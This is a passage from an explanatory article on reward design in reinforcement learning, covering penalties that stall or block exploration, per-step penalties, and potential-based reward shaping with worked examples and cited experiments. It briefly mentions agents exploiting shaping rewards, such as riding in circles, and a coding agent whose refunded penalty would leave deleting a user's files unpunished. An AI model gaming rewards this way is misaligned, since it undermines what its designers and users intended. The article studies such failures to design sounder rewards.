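A more likely reason is that an agent can do quite well in this task before it learns to use the object it saw. Walking to the junction and guessing earns 0.5 on average, and even 100 moves would reduce that by only 0.12, so the agent still gains by moving. On the hidden path, guessing earns very little, so the penalty is much larger relative to the expected reward. An experiment could test this by making a guess at the junction less likely to succeed, for example by offering ten objects instead of two.

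### Robots that stand still

Engineers met the same problem when they trained robots to walk. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained policies in simulation for ANYmal, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. They wanted it to move at a commanded speed without wasting energy or moving unnaturally. A small penalty on the force and speed of a robot's joints leaves its movements looking unnatural, but a large one makes the robot stand still.

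Early in training, standing still tends to score better than trying to walk because it takes little effort, while attempts to walk take a lot and often fail. In this case, an episode also ended with a penalty of 1 if the robot's body hit the ground. The untrained policy already tended to keep the robot standing, so the safe option did not have to be learned first. Language-model agents can settle into similar inaction when a failed attempt earns less reward than doing nothing.

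Hwangbo and colleagues solved the problem by phasing the penalties in. They multiplied every penalty by a factor k, except for the one that measured the task itself, such as the difference between the robot's speed and the commanded speed. The factor started at 0.3, and after each update of the policy they replaced it with

new k = k^0.997.

Since k is less than 1, raising it to a power slightly below 1 makes it a little larger. It reaches about 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot therefore learned to move before it learned to move efficiently.

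The trained policy drove the real robot at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record, and used less power than the best existing controller when following commands. The method also included a much more accurate simulation of the robot's motors, so these results do not show how much the schedule contributed. The team also bases its explanation of why robots stand still on what it observed in training, without calculating which behaviour is best under the full penalties.

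Phasing in a penalty is useful even when the designer wants to reduce the penalised behaviour for its own sake. For example, a robot that wastes energy drains its battery, so saving energy can be part of the goal. The penalty stays small until the robot can pursue the rest of the goal, then grows to nearly its intended size by the end of training.

In the sacrifice example, the agent's skill determines the ideal schedule, because sacrificing stays worthwhile only while the penalty is less than 9q − 4. The designer can start with a penalty just under 0.5, then raise it towards 3.2 as the agent's finishing rate reaches 80% and towards 4.1 as it reaches 90%.

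Raising the penalty faster than this may drive the agent back to cashing in. Hwangbo and colleagues tied their schedule to the number of updates instead of the robot's skill, so they had to choose the pace in advance. They suggest setting the starting factor by watching whether the robot tends to stand still in the first hundred or so updates. They also suggest choosing a pace that brings the factor to about 0.9 or more by the end of training. They suspect many other gradual schedules would work about as well.

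If the penalty ends up above 5, no schedule will help, because cashing in is then the better choice even for an agent that always finishes.

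## Can penalties help an agent explore?

The harmful penalties in the previous section fell on moves that the agent had to try in order to learn. A penalty on every action can do the opposite and push the agent towards actions it has not tried. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate of Q* for each action in each state. In the version they studied, the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, and then replaces that estimate with

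reward + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state).

Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Until the agent first reaches it, every update leaves the estimates at zero, so the agent keeps no record of what it has tried and moves at random. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows that the average number of steps to the goal can then grow exponentially with the number of states. If the agent instead receives a penalty of 1 for each action, the average grows at most with the cube of the number of states.

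### A corridor worked by hand

Suppose a corridor has four squares, with the start in square 1 and the goal in square 4. Each move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. The agent can only go right from square 1. Elsewhere, it goes left if its estimates for the two moves are equal.

| Move | Estimates before the move | Direction | New estimate for that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from square 1 | right 0 | right | −1 |
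| 2, from square 2 | left 0, right 0 | left | −2 |
| 3, from square 1 | right −1 | right | −1 |
| 4, from square 2 | left −2, right 0 | right | −1 |
| 5, from square 3 | left 0, right 0 | left | −2 |
| 6, from square 2 | left −2, right −1 | right | −1 |
| 7, from square 3 | left −2, right 0 | right, to the goal | −1 |

The agent takes one wrong turn in square 2 and one in square 3. Each wrong turn lowers the estimate for going left, so the untried move to the right looks better the next time. The agent reaches the goal in 7 moves, while one that moves at random needs 9 on average. In a corridor of 60 squares, it needs 175 moves, and the random agent needs 3,481 on average.

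The final estimates for the five possible moves add up to −7, and the agent made seven moves. The total always equals minus the number of moves made when such an agent reaches the goal, which explains the cubic limit. An estimate never falls below the true return of its action, which is at worst −n in a problem with n states. If each state has at most n actions, the total can't fall below −n³, so the agent must reach the goal within n³ moves.

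Random wandering in a plain corridor is slow, but not exponentially slow. It is much slower when mistakes undo the agent's progress. Suppose the goal is twenty moves ahead, and from each square after the first, the only other move leads back to the start. An agent that wanders at random needs about 1.6 million moves on average to reach the goal. An agent that receives a penalty of 1 per move needs at most 609, by the same counting argument.

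*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons) also shows that no method that starts without knowing what the actions do can improve on cubic growth in the worst case. Keeping a map helps in some problems, however. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) finds that knowing the layout in advance can reduce the number of steps further.

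These limits assume that an action always has the same effect in a given state. If effects are random, bad luck can push an action's estimate below its true value, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never try that action again. Koenig reports that researchers call this "sticking". It is another example of the hot stove effect, and penalising every action doesn't prevent it.

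### Optimism about the untried

The agent in the corridor explores because its starting estimates are too high. Every route to the goal brings a total penalty of at least 1, so an estimate of 0 is higher than any return the agent can achieve. Researchers call this approach optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent treats an untried action as very good until experience shows otherwise.

The optimism depends on how the starting estimates compare with the rewards, so it doesn't require a penalty. Koenig proves the same cubic limit for an agent that receives only a discounted reward of 1 at the goal, if its estimates start at 1 instead of 0.

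*Reward function and initial values*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, gives a rule for comparing the agent's initial value estimates with the reward r for an ordinary step. The threshold is r/(1 − γ), the return from receiving r forever. If the estimates start above this threshold, the agent's first visits lower them, so it prefers places it has not visited. If they start below it, visits raise them, and the agent keeps returning to familiar places. If they start at the threshold, the agent wanders at random.

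With γ = 0.9 and starting estimates of 0, a penalty of 1 per step puts the line at −10 and encourages exploration, while a bonus of 1 per step puts it at +10 and discourages exploration. Matignon and colleagues left out the maze runs with starting estimates below the line because the agent took too long to reach the goal. When the estimates started far above the line, the agent found the goal quickly at first, but then kept exploring and took longer routes than necessary.

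### Shifting every reward by a constant

A designer can make an agent optimistic without changing its starting estimates by subtracting the same amount from every reward. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant b to every reward has the same effect as lowering the starting estimates by b/(1 − γ). The paper applies this to neural networks, whose estimates usually start near zero. A downward shift therefore encourages exploration, while an upward shift makes the agent cautious about actions it has not tried.

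Caution helps an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings, because the agent can't test whether an untried action is as good as it looks. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with such recordings, shifting rewards up improved performance and shifting them down made it worse. When agents could explore, a downward shift of 0.5 helped a standard Q-learning network in a set of five tasks.

In the same experiments, a bonus for novelty made the network perform worse than it did without one. At the start of training, everything is new, so the bonus raises every reward and makes the starting estimates too pessimistic. The bonus helped once the team subtracted a constant from it so that it was never positive. The agent then received a larger penalty for familiar actions than for new ones. The team has no theory of how large the constant should be.

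In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward changes the return of every policy by b/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. If the agent can end the task early, a negative b acts as a penalty on each step and favours policies that finish sooner.

Lowering every reward can also fail to encourage exploration when an episode can end early. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the sacrifice example starts with estimates of 0 and happens to cash in first. Its estimate for cashing in becomes 4, so it never tries the sacrifice. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't help, because cashing in still returns 3, which is more than the sacrifice's estimate of 0.

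The designer can fix this by penalising the agent at the end of the episode for all the steps it will no longer take. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step from the next step onwards adds up to 9. Cashing in now returns 4 − 1 − 9 = −6, so the agent tries the sacrifice next. Sacrificing and then finishing returns −1. Both returns are 10 lower than in the original task, so sacrificing is still better by 5.

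This optimism also overcomes a penalty of 2 on the sacrifice, which made the beginner in the first section stop sacrificing. That beginner valued the sacrifice according to its poor play in state B, but the Q-learning agent uses the highest estimate in B, which stays at 0 until the agent has tried both moves there. Its estimate for the sacrifice is −3, still above the −6 for cashing in, so it keeps going back to B and learns to finish.

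The argument applies to agents that choose actions by comparing stored value estimates. Policy-gradient agents instead adjust their action probabilities directly, and subtracting the same amount from every return doesn't change their average update.

### Rewards designed for fast learning

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compares rewards that all lead to the same best policy. In a corridor of 60 squares with γ = 0.95, Q-learning learned faster with a penalty of 1 per step than with a reward of 1 at the goal. Using both worked about as well as using the penalty alone.

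They attribute part of the difference to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. At the far end of the corridor, wasting a step lowers the return by only 0.0024 if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. With a penalty for each step, it lowers the return by 0.0485, which is easier to distinguish from errors in the estimates. But multiplying the goal reward by 20 would produce the same gap, and an agent with starting estimates of 0 would still have to find the goal by wandering. The larger gap therefore can't explain why the penalty helps before the agent first reaches the goal.

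Sowerby and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for rewards with a large action gap. It favours rewards that would lead to the right behaviour even if the agent looked only a short way ahead. When the program could set a separate reward for each square of the corridor, it made every reward before the goal negative. This prevents the agent from collecting rewards along the way instead of finishing.

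Smaller penalties at milestones did not always help. Reducing the penalty from 1 to 0.7 on every third square made learning slower than using the full penalty throughout with a reward at the goal. Milestone rewards that increased towards the goal worked better than equal ones. The designer has to specify the best policy before using the program, so it does not protect against the designer being wrong about which moves are good.

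### Two versions of the mountain car

Mountain car is a standard test in which a car has to reach a flag on a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain speed. As with the sacrifice, the agent must make a move that seems to take it further from its goal.

In the standard *Mountain Car* from Gym, a widely used library of test tasks, the agent is penalised 1 point for every step, whether or not the car accelerates. In *MountainCarContinuous v0*, it receives 100 points for reaching the flag and is penalised only for the force it uses, so waiting carries no penalty. According to the task's description, an agent that doesn't reach the flag soon enough will learn not to move.

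In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained agents on a harder mountain car task, with a deeper valley that could trap the car. They gave some agents a reward of 1 at the flag and others a penalty of 1 per step. During training, they moved the car back to its starting position at random times.

When only reaching the flag was rewarded, moderately frequent resets sped up learning because the car reached the flag more often. When each step was penalised, resets made little difference, and very frequent ones were slightly harmful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that finding the flag was no longer the main difficulty.

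This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured the effect of resets, not of the penalty itself. The team also tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for the two kinds of reward. But with 2,048 runs for each reset rate, the different response to resets is unlikely to be due to chance.

### A penalty for repeated observations

*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty used to stop a language model from repeating itself. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation in which the agent reads descriptions and types commands. One task was to find a mug, cool it in the fridge and put it in the coffee machine. Without the penalty, the agent sometimes repeated a failed command until it had used up its 50 steps.

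The agent received a penalty whenever the response to a command exactly matched text it had already received in that episode. Impossible commands all produced the same message, "Nothing happens.", so the agent could make one such mistake without a penalty but received one for every later mistake, even if it tried a different command. Looking in a new place usually produced new text and therefore no penalty.

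Each penalty was 1/40 of the reward for success. The agent could also be penalised for useful steps, such as returning to a place where nothing had changed, but even ten penalties added up to only a quarter of that reward. A penalty of 1/10 made training unstable, and 1/100 had no clear effect.

To isolate the effect of the penalty, the team trained two agents that differed only in whether they received it. After 100 training steps, they tested both in rooms neither had seen.

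| Result in unfamiliar rooms | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that produced repeated text | 62% | 37% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 69% | 42% |
| Different places visited per episode | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the object | 65% | 86% |
| Successful episodes | 34% | 52% |

The penalised agent explored more than the other agent before it succeeded more often in training, which suggests that exploration led to the higher success rate. After 50 training steps, both agents succeeded in about 21% of training episodes, but the penalised agent already received about 22 different observations per episode, compared with 15 for the other. The team trained each version only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

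With longer training, the penalised agent completed 94% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91% for the best earlier method in Dupty and colleagues' comparison. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded in 78% of tasks, compared with 65% for an earlier method called GiGPO. It repeated itself at 41% of WebShop steps, and the GiGPO agent did so at 43%, so the drop in repetition probably explains little of that gain.

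### Is doing nothing free?

These penalties help because an agent can't avoid them by doing nothing. In the corridor and the standard mountain car, every step carries the same penalty, so the agent gains nothing by staying where it is. In ALFWorld, an agent that does nothing useful soon sees the same text again and is penalised for it, while one that explores can often avoid the penalty.

In the hidden-path experiment, by contrast, the penalty applied only to steps off the path, so agents could avoid it by staying on safe squares. If every step had instead carried a penalty of 1/128, an agent that stayed on safe squares for all 128 steps would have lost 1 in total. But the agents would still have had to find the goal, which most of them rarely did even without a penalty.

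A penalty on every action can still discourage exploration if the agent has a quick way to end the episode. In the sacrifice example, a beginner that picks at random in B averages 4.5 − 1.9k from a sacrifice when each step carries a penalty of k. Cashing in returns 4 − k, so the beginner does better by cashing in once k exceeds about 0.56. That is a tenth of the penalty at which cashing in becomes the best policy for an agent that always finishes.

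## Can a penalty be written so that it never changes the best behaviour?

The penalties in the earlier sections misled agents partly because the agents never got them back. Once an agent had paid for a sacrifice, its return stayed lower by that amount, however well the sacrifice turned out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to write a penalty that the agent later recovers. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds this to its reward:

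F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, a move to a much less promising state gives a negative F, which acts as a penalty, and a move to a much more promising one gives a bonus. Subject to some conditions about how episodes end, this leaves the best policies unchanged, even if the designer's guesses are wrong.

### A penalty with a refund

Suppose the designer in the sacrifice example thinks state B looks bad because the agent has just given something up to get there, and so sets Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −6. The end of the episode also counts as a state, with a potential of 0.

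| Move | Task reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cash in | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 4 |
| sacrifice | 0 | 0.9 × (−6) − 0 = −5.4 | −5.4 |
| finish | 10 | 0.9 × 0 + 6 = 6 | 16 |
| blunder | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 |

The sacrifice now brings an immediate penalty of 5.4. A plain penalty of that size would make cashing in the best choice, because 5.4 exceeds the gap of 5. But here the agent gets 6 back when it leaves B, which is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 from A. Sacrificing and then finishing therefore returns −5.4 + 0.9 × 16 = 9, as it did without the penalty. Sacrificing and then blundering still returns 0.

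With the refund, the beginner that picks at random in B still averages 4.5 from a sacrifice. A plain penalty of 2 lowered that average to 2.5 and made cashing in look better. The refund prevents this for any agent that judges the sacrifice by the complete returns of its own episodes, because the shaping doesn't change the return of any episode that starts in A.

The refund keeps its value even if the agent delays. If B had a third move, "wait", that left the agent in B, each wait would add 0.9 × (−6) + 6 = 0.6 to the agent's reward, exactly offsetting the loss from receiving the 6 one step later.

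In chess, the potential could be −0.1 for each point of material the program has lost. Giving up a queen and a rook would subtract 1.4 from the program's reward during the game, and the program would get the 1.4 back at the end. Without discounting, a checkmate that needed both sacrifices would score 1 and a draw 0. Under the plain penalty for lost material, the same checkmate scored −0.4, so a draw was better.

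A penalty should be refunded if it is only meant as advice to the agent, but not if the designer objects to the outcome itself. If a coding agent lost points for deleting a user's files and got them back at the end of the task, deleting the files would not lower its final score.

### Why the guesses cancel out

To see why this works for any potential, add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

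(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. The same happens at every later state, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potential is 0 where the episode ends, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

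The cancelling also removes the reward that misled the bicycle agent into riding in circles. Single moves around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*), but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

A second proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, shows what happens to each action value. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action by its reward and the best action value in the next state:

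Q*(s,a) = average of [r + γ × max Q*(s′,a′)]

The average is over the states that might come next. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The reward in the shaped task is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the equation is the Bellman equation for that task, with Q* − Φ as the action values. Only one set of values satisfies it, so each action value in the shaped task equals the original one minus Φ(s).

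All the actions in a state share the same Φ(s), so the order of their values and the gaps between them stay the same. In state B, for example, the value of finishing rises from 10 to 16 and the value of blundering rises from 0 to 6. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values of any policy, so a policy that is nearly the best in the shaped task is also nearly the best in the original.

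### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if a designer adds rewards that don't fit the formula for any potential, then in some task no policy that is best with those rewards is best without them.

The plain penalty of 2 on sacrificing does not fit the formula. It adds nothing to cashing in, finishing or blundering, which all end the episode, so Φ(A) and Φ(B) would both have to be 0, and the formula would then add nothing to sacrificing either. The penalty does not change the best policy in the original example, but it would if the reward for finishing were 6 instead of 10. Sacrificing would then return 5.4 without the penalty and 3.4 with it, so the penalty would make cashing in the best choice. The penalty with a refund would leave the return at 5.4.

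A penalty that doesn't fit the formula can still be harmless in a particular task. A penalty of 1,000 for blundering, for instance, leaves the best policy in the example unchanged. But only the potential-based form is safe in every task. For a single known task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. To use the changes in that set that aren't potential-based, a designer has to know something about the task, such as the gap of 5 in the example.

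### The ideal penalty

Since any potential is safe, the designer can look for the most helpful one. Ng and colleagues suggested the true value of each state under the best policy, written V*. In the sacrifice example, V*(A) = 9 and V*(B) = 10, which gives these shaped rewards:

| Move | Task reward + 0.9 × next potential − current potential | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| cash in | 4 + 0 − 9 | −5 |
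| sacrifice | 0 + 9 − 9 | 0 |
| finish | 10 + 0 − 10 | 0 |
| blunder | 0 + 0 − 10 | −10 |

These are the advantages from the table in the first section. The best move in each state carries no penalty, and the penalty for any other move equals what the agent loses by making it. Neither the sacrifice nor the blunder receives any reward from the task, but now only the blunder is penalised.

The shaped reward is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s). The average of r + γV*(s′) is Q*(s,a), so the average shaped reward is the advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s). If chance affects where a move leads, a good move can still bring a negative reward when the agent is unlucky.

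With this potential, an agent can choose correctly by looking only at the next reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, mentions earlier work in which Westenbroek and colleagues trained robots with a discount factor of 0. Westenbroek's team found that a less accurate potential required a higher discount factor.

But to use V* as Φ, the designer must already know the solution. To set Φ(B) = 10, the designer has to know that B offers a reward of 10 and that the agent should take it. In chess, the designer would have to know the result of every position under perfect play. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, call this a circular problem, because the designer needs the solution to help the agent find it.

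A rough estimate can be useful. In the sacrifice example, sacrificing gives a higher next reward than cashing in whenever 0.9 × Φ(B) is more than 4, so any guess for Φ(B) above about 4.4 is good enough. Ng and colleagues tested an estimate of this kind in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 moves away had a potential of −10. According to Adamczyk and colleagues, such potentials greatly sped up learning in grid worlds.

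### Where the episode ends

The cancelling argument leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, moving to the first earns 1,000γ and moving to the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

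Leaving out the shaping reward on the final move would not solve this, because the states just before the two endings could differ in potential by the same amount. Grześ solves it by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops. The designer of a chess program could easily forget to do this. The queen is still missing at checkmate, so a potential that counts material stays at −0.9 unless the designer resets it, and the penalty for losing the queen is never cancelled.

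Tasks that never end need a different condition. Discounting normally shrinks the leftover term to zero, but *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this can fail if potentials grow without limit. The potential can then grow as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the agent never has to give back the extra reward it has gained. Keeping all potentials within fixed limits prevents this.

When potentials are negative, setting the final potential to 0 gives the agent a positive shaping reward for any ending, including a disaster. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this in their grid with lava, where the potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal as the straight-line distance to the goal shrank. Halfway there, stepping into lava ended the episode and earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

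Dying was never the best policy, since reaching the goal earned the same total shaping reward plus the task reward. But the agents took time to learn this. When they had the wider field of view, 53% of episodes with shaping ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps, compared with 23% without it. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy therefore does not prevent harmful mistakes during training.

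Time limits raise a similar problem. Grześ also requires a potential of 0 when time runs out, but the agent then receives a reward that offsets its earlier penalties. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term was at most about 4% of the largest potential, a small departure from the guarantee.

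### A safe potential can still slow learning

The theorem covers which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering exploration away from useful states.

The penalty with a refund can do this to the Q-learning agent from the previous section. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the agent sacrifices first. It hasn't learned about the refund yet, so its estimate for the sacrifice drops to −5.4. It then finishes and learns that finishing is worth 16. But the next time it is in A, it cashes in, because its estimate for cashing in is still 0, which is higher than −5.4. That estimate rises to 4, and the agent never sacrifices again unless it explores at random. One more sacrifice would correct the estimate for sacrificing to −5.4 + 0.9 × 16 =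 9.

With V* as the potential, the same agent makes at most one mistake in each state. If it cashes in, its estimate falls to −5, and it sacrifices next time. If it blunders, its estimate falls to −10, and it finishes next time.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiment shows how much the quality of the guess matters. The only way across the lava was through a gap. A potential based on the shortest open path led agents to the gap. With this potential and the wider view, agents reached the goal in 93% of episodes after training, compared with 76% without shaping. The potential based on straight-line distance ignored the lava, and agents trained with it succeeded in 61% of episodes, although the runs varied so much that the shortfall could be due to chance.

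### Scale and offset

Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid. Q-learning agents whose estimates started at 0 soon found the goal efficiently. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on good routes after 100,000 steps.

The agent explores too much if its value estimates start too high, and too little if they start too low. These starting estimates are hard to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko suggest adjusting the potential instead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on Q-learning's updates as adding the potential to the starting estimates.

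Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change the best policy, but it changes the reward for every step. With γ = 0.99, for example, lowering these potentials by 100 adds 1 to the reward for each step before the last and 100 to the reward for the last step.

Müller and Kudenko tried such shifts in the mountain car task, where each step carries a penalty of 1. They used the car's speed as the potential, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it turns around. Of the shifts they tried, only adding 0 or 1 per step produced agents that reliably solved the task. Adding 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked best.

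The same kind of shift can hurt performance when the episode ends in failure. In Cart Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Shifts that added to the reward for each step left the agents' performance close to zero. A likely reason is that the agent received a large extra reward when the pole fell.

If the potential just before the goal is larger than the reward for reaching it, the last step brings a negative reward, and the agent may at first learn to avoid the goal. Discounting can also turn a small improvement into a penalty. With γ = 0.9, a move from a potential of 9 to one of 9.9 gives a reward of 0.9 × 9.9 − 9 = −0.09, even though the designer considers the new state better.

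### A running humanoid

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids and other simple tasks. In 2023, Jeon and colleagues tried it on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to follow commands for running speed and turning. They tested three pieces of advice alongside the task's rewards: keep the body upright, keep it 0.6 metres above the ground, and keep the legs straight and symmetrical. One group of robots received the advice as ordinary rewards at every step, a second received it as potentials, and a third received no advice. The team trained each group ten times.

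Potentials sped up learning only slightly, but they made the results more consistent. The variance in final reward between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with ordinary rewards and 2.03 with no advice. Robots without advice tended to run with their legs turned inwards and often fell when turning. Advice corrected this, whether given as potentials or as ordinary rewards.

Ordinary rewards influenced the robots' height more strongly than potentials did. With ordinary rewards, the body stayed at an average of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designers' target. That target was only a guess, and potentials let the robots depart from it. Their average height rose to 0.639 metres, and they earned slightly more reward for the task itself.

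The team then varied the weight of each piece of advice from a tenth to ten times its usual value. Performance changed much less with potentials than with ordinary rewards. A heavily weighted ordinary reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a runner's body naturally leans and sways. Potentials' tolerance of different weights may matter more than faster learning to a designer who doesn't know how large a penalty should be.

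The guarantee did not fully hold for the robots, however. Training was unstable with the proper formula, so the team used Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount factor, while still discounting the agent's returns at 0.99. This is equivalent to proper shaping plus an ordinary reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) at each step, so the best behaviour can change, but only as much as that extra reward would change it.

In the sacrifice example, where γ = 0.9, the same shortcut would make the agent lose 6 on entering B and get back 6 on leaving, which is worth 5.4 when discounted to A. Sacrificing and then finishing would therefore return 8.4 instead of 9. Cashing in would become the best choice only if the designer set Φ(B) below −50.

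### Learning the potential

A designer without a good guess for the potential can let a program learn it during training. Adamczyk and colleagues used the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a fixed scale, as the potential. This requires changing one line of code in a standard algorithm. They tested it on 40 Atari video games and got the best overall results with a scale of about 2.

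That evidence has two weaknesses. The proof that learning settles down covers only scales below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is never more than 1 and is about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. And the comparisons of individual games use whichever of six scales scored best on each game, which favours the proposed method.

A potential that changes during training can also change the best behaviour, unless the bonus for leaving a state uses the same value of the potential as the penalty for entering it. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 5.4 for entering B while Φ(B) = −6, and the designer raises Φ(B) to −0.4 before the agent leaves. If the bonus for leaving uses the new value, it is only 0.4, or 0.36 when discounted back to A. Sacrificing and then finishing now returns 9 − 5.4 + 0.36 = 3.96, slightly less than cashing in.

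Bahrpeyma describes a rule from Devlin and Kudenko that avoids this by using the same version of the potential when the agent enters a state and when it leaves. Many agents also learn from stored experience, and for these Bahrpeyma warns against updating only one of the two potentials in a stored reward. Updating both is consistent, but then the rewards the agent learns from keep changing.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (June 2026) built potentials from the judgements of a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text. The designer writes a short goal, such as "Open a drawer." The model compares pairs of pictures from training and picks the one in each pair that is closer to the goal. A second, smaller network learns from these choices to give each picture a score between 0 and 0.9, which serves as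 the potential. The score stays below the task's reward of 1 so that reaching the goal remains attractive.

The experiments used simulated robot arms and models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They compared the method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward. Both methods also received the task's own reward, which the robot earned only while the object was in its goal position. The table compares each method with training on the task reward alone.

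| Task | Correct choices by the model | Score used as a potential | Score used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75% | faster learning | similar improvement |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70% | faster learning | interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60% | faster learning | interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59% | faster learning | interfered with learning |
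| Open a window | 55% | faster learning | similar improvement |

Always picking the same side would have been right 49.5% of the time, so some of these judgements were only slightly better than chance. On the button task, the agent learned faster with the potential than with a reward that people had designed using the exact positions of the robot and the button. The burner task shows that a direct reward can be unsafe even when the judgements are fairly accurate. However, each result comes from only five training runs, and learning was slower and less reliable in the kitchen tasks than in the others.

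On two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model was right 48% and 49% of the time. The potentials still gave slightly better results than the task reward alone. This is surprising because random advice should not help. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a few good judgements helped, or that the shaping made the robots explore more.

To test how the advice's accuracy affected learning, they replaced the model on the door task with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 robots at each level. Shaping clearly helped from 60% accuracy upwards. Below 50%, it pushed robots away from the goal, and they tended to do worse at first than robots with no shaping. Even when every judgement was wrong, the robots learned to open the door.

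## Can single actions be penalised safely?

Designers usually object to an action, but a potential assigns values to states. In the sacrifice example, a designer who dislikes cashing in can't express this directly with a state potential, because lowering Φ(A) affects both moves from A equally and the potential must be 0 wherever the episode ends.

In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to cover this case by giving a number Φ(s,a) to each action in each state. Their look-ahead advice adds this to the agent's reward:

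γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. As with state potentials, the terms cancel over an episode, leaving only −Φ(s,a), so the agent learns the original action value minus Φ(s,a). Unlike a state potential, an action potential can change the order of the action values in a state. To restore the original order, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

### A warning against cashing in

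Suppose the designer sets Φ(A, cash in) = −6 and leaves every other potential at 0.

| Action in A | Value in the task | Added reward | Learned value | Learned value + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cash in | 4 | 0.9 × 0 + 6 = 6 | 10 | 4 |
| sacrifice | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The agent receives an added reward of 6 for the move the designer warned against. If it chose actions by its learned values alone, it would make that move. The warning affects behaviour only through the rule for choosing actions, and the added reward cancels the warning as the agent gains experience. Bahrpeyma therefore warns that such advice is sound only if it changes how the agent selects actions.

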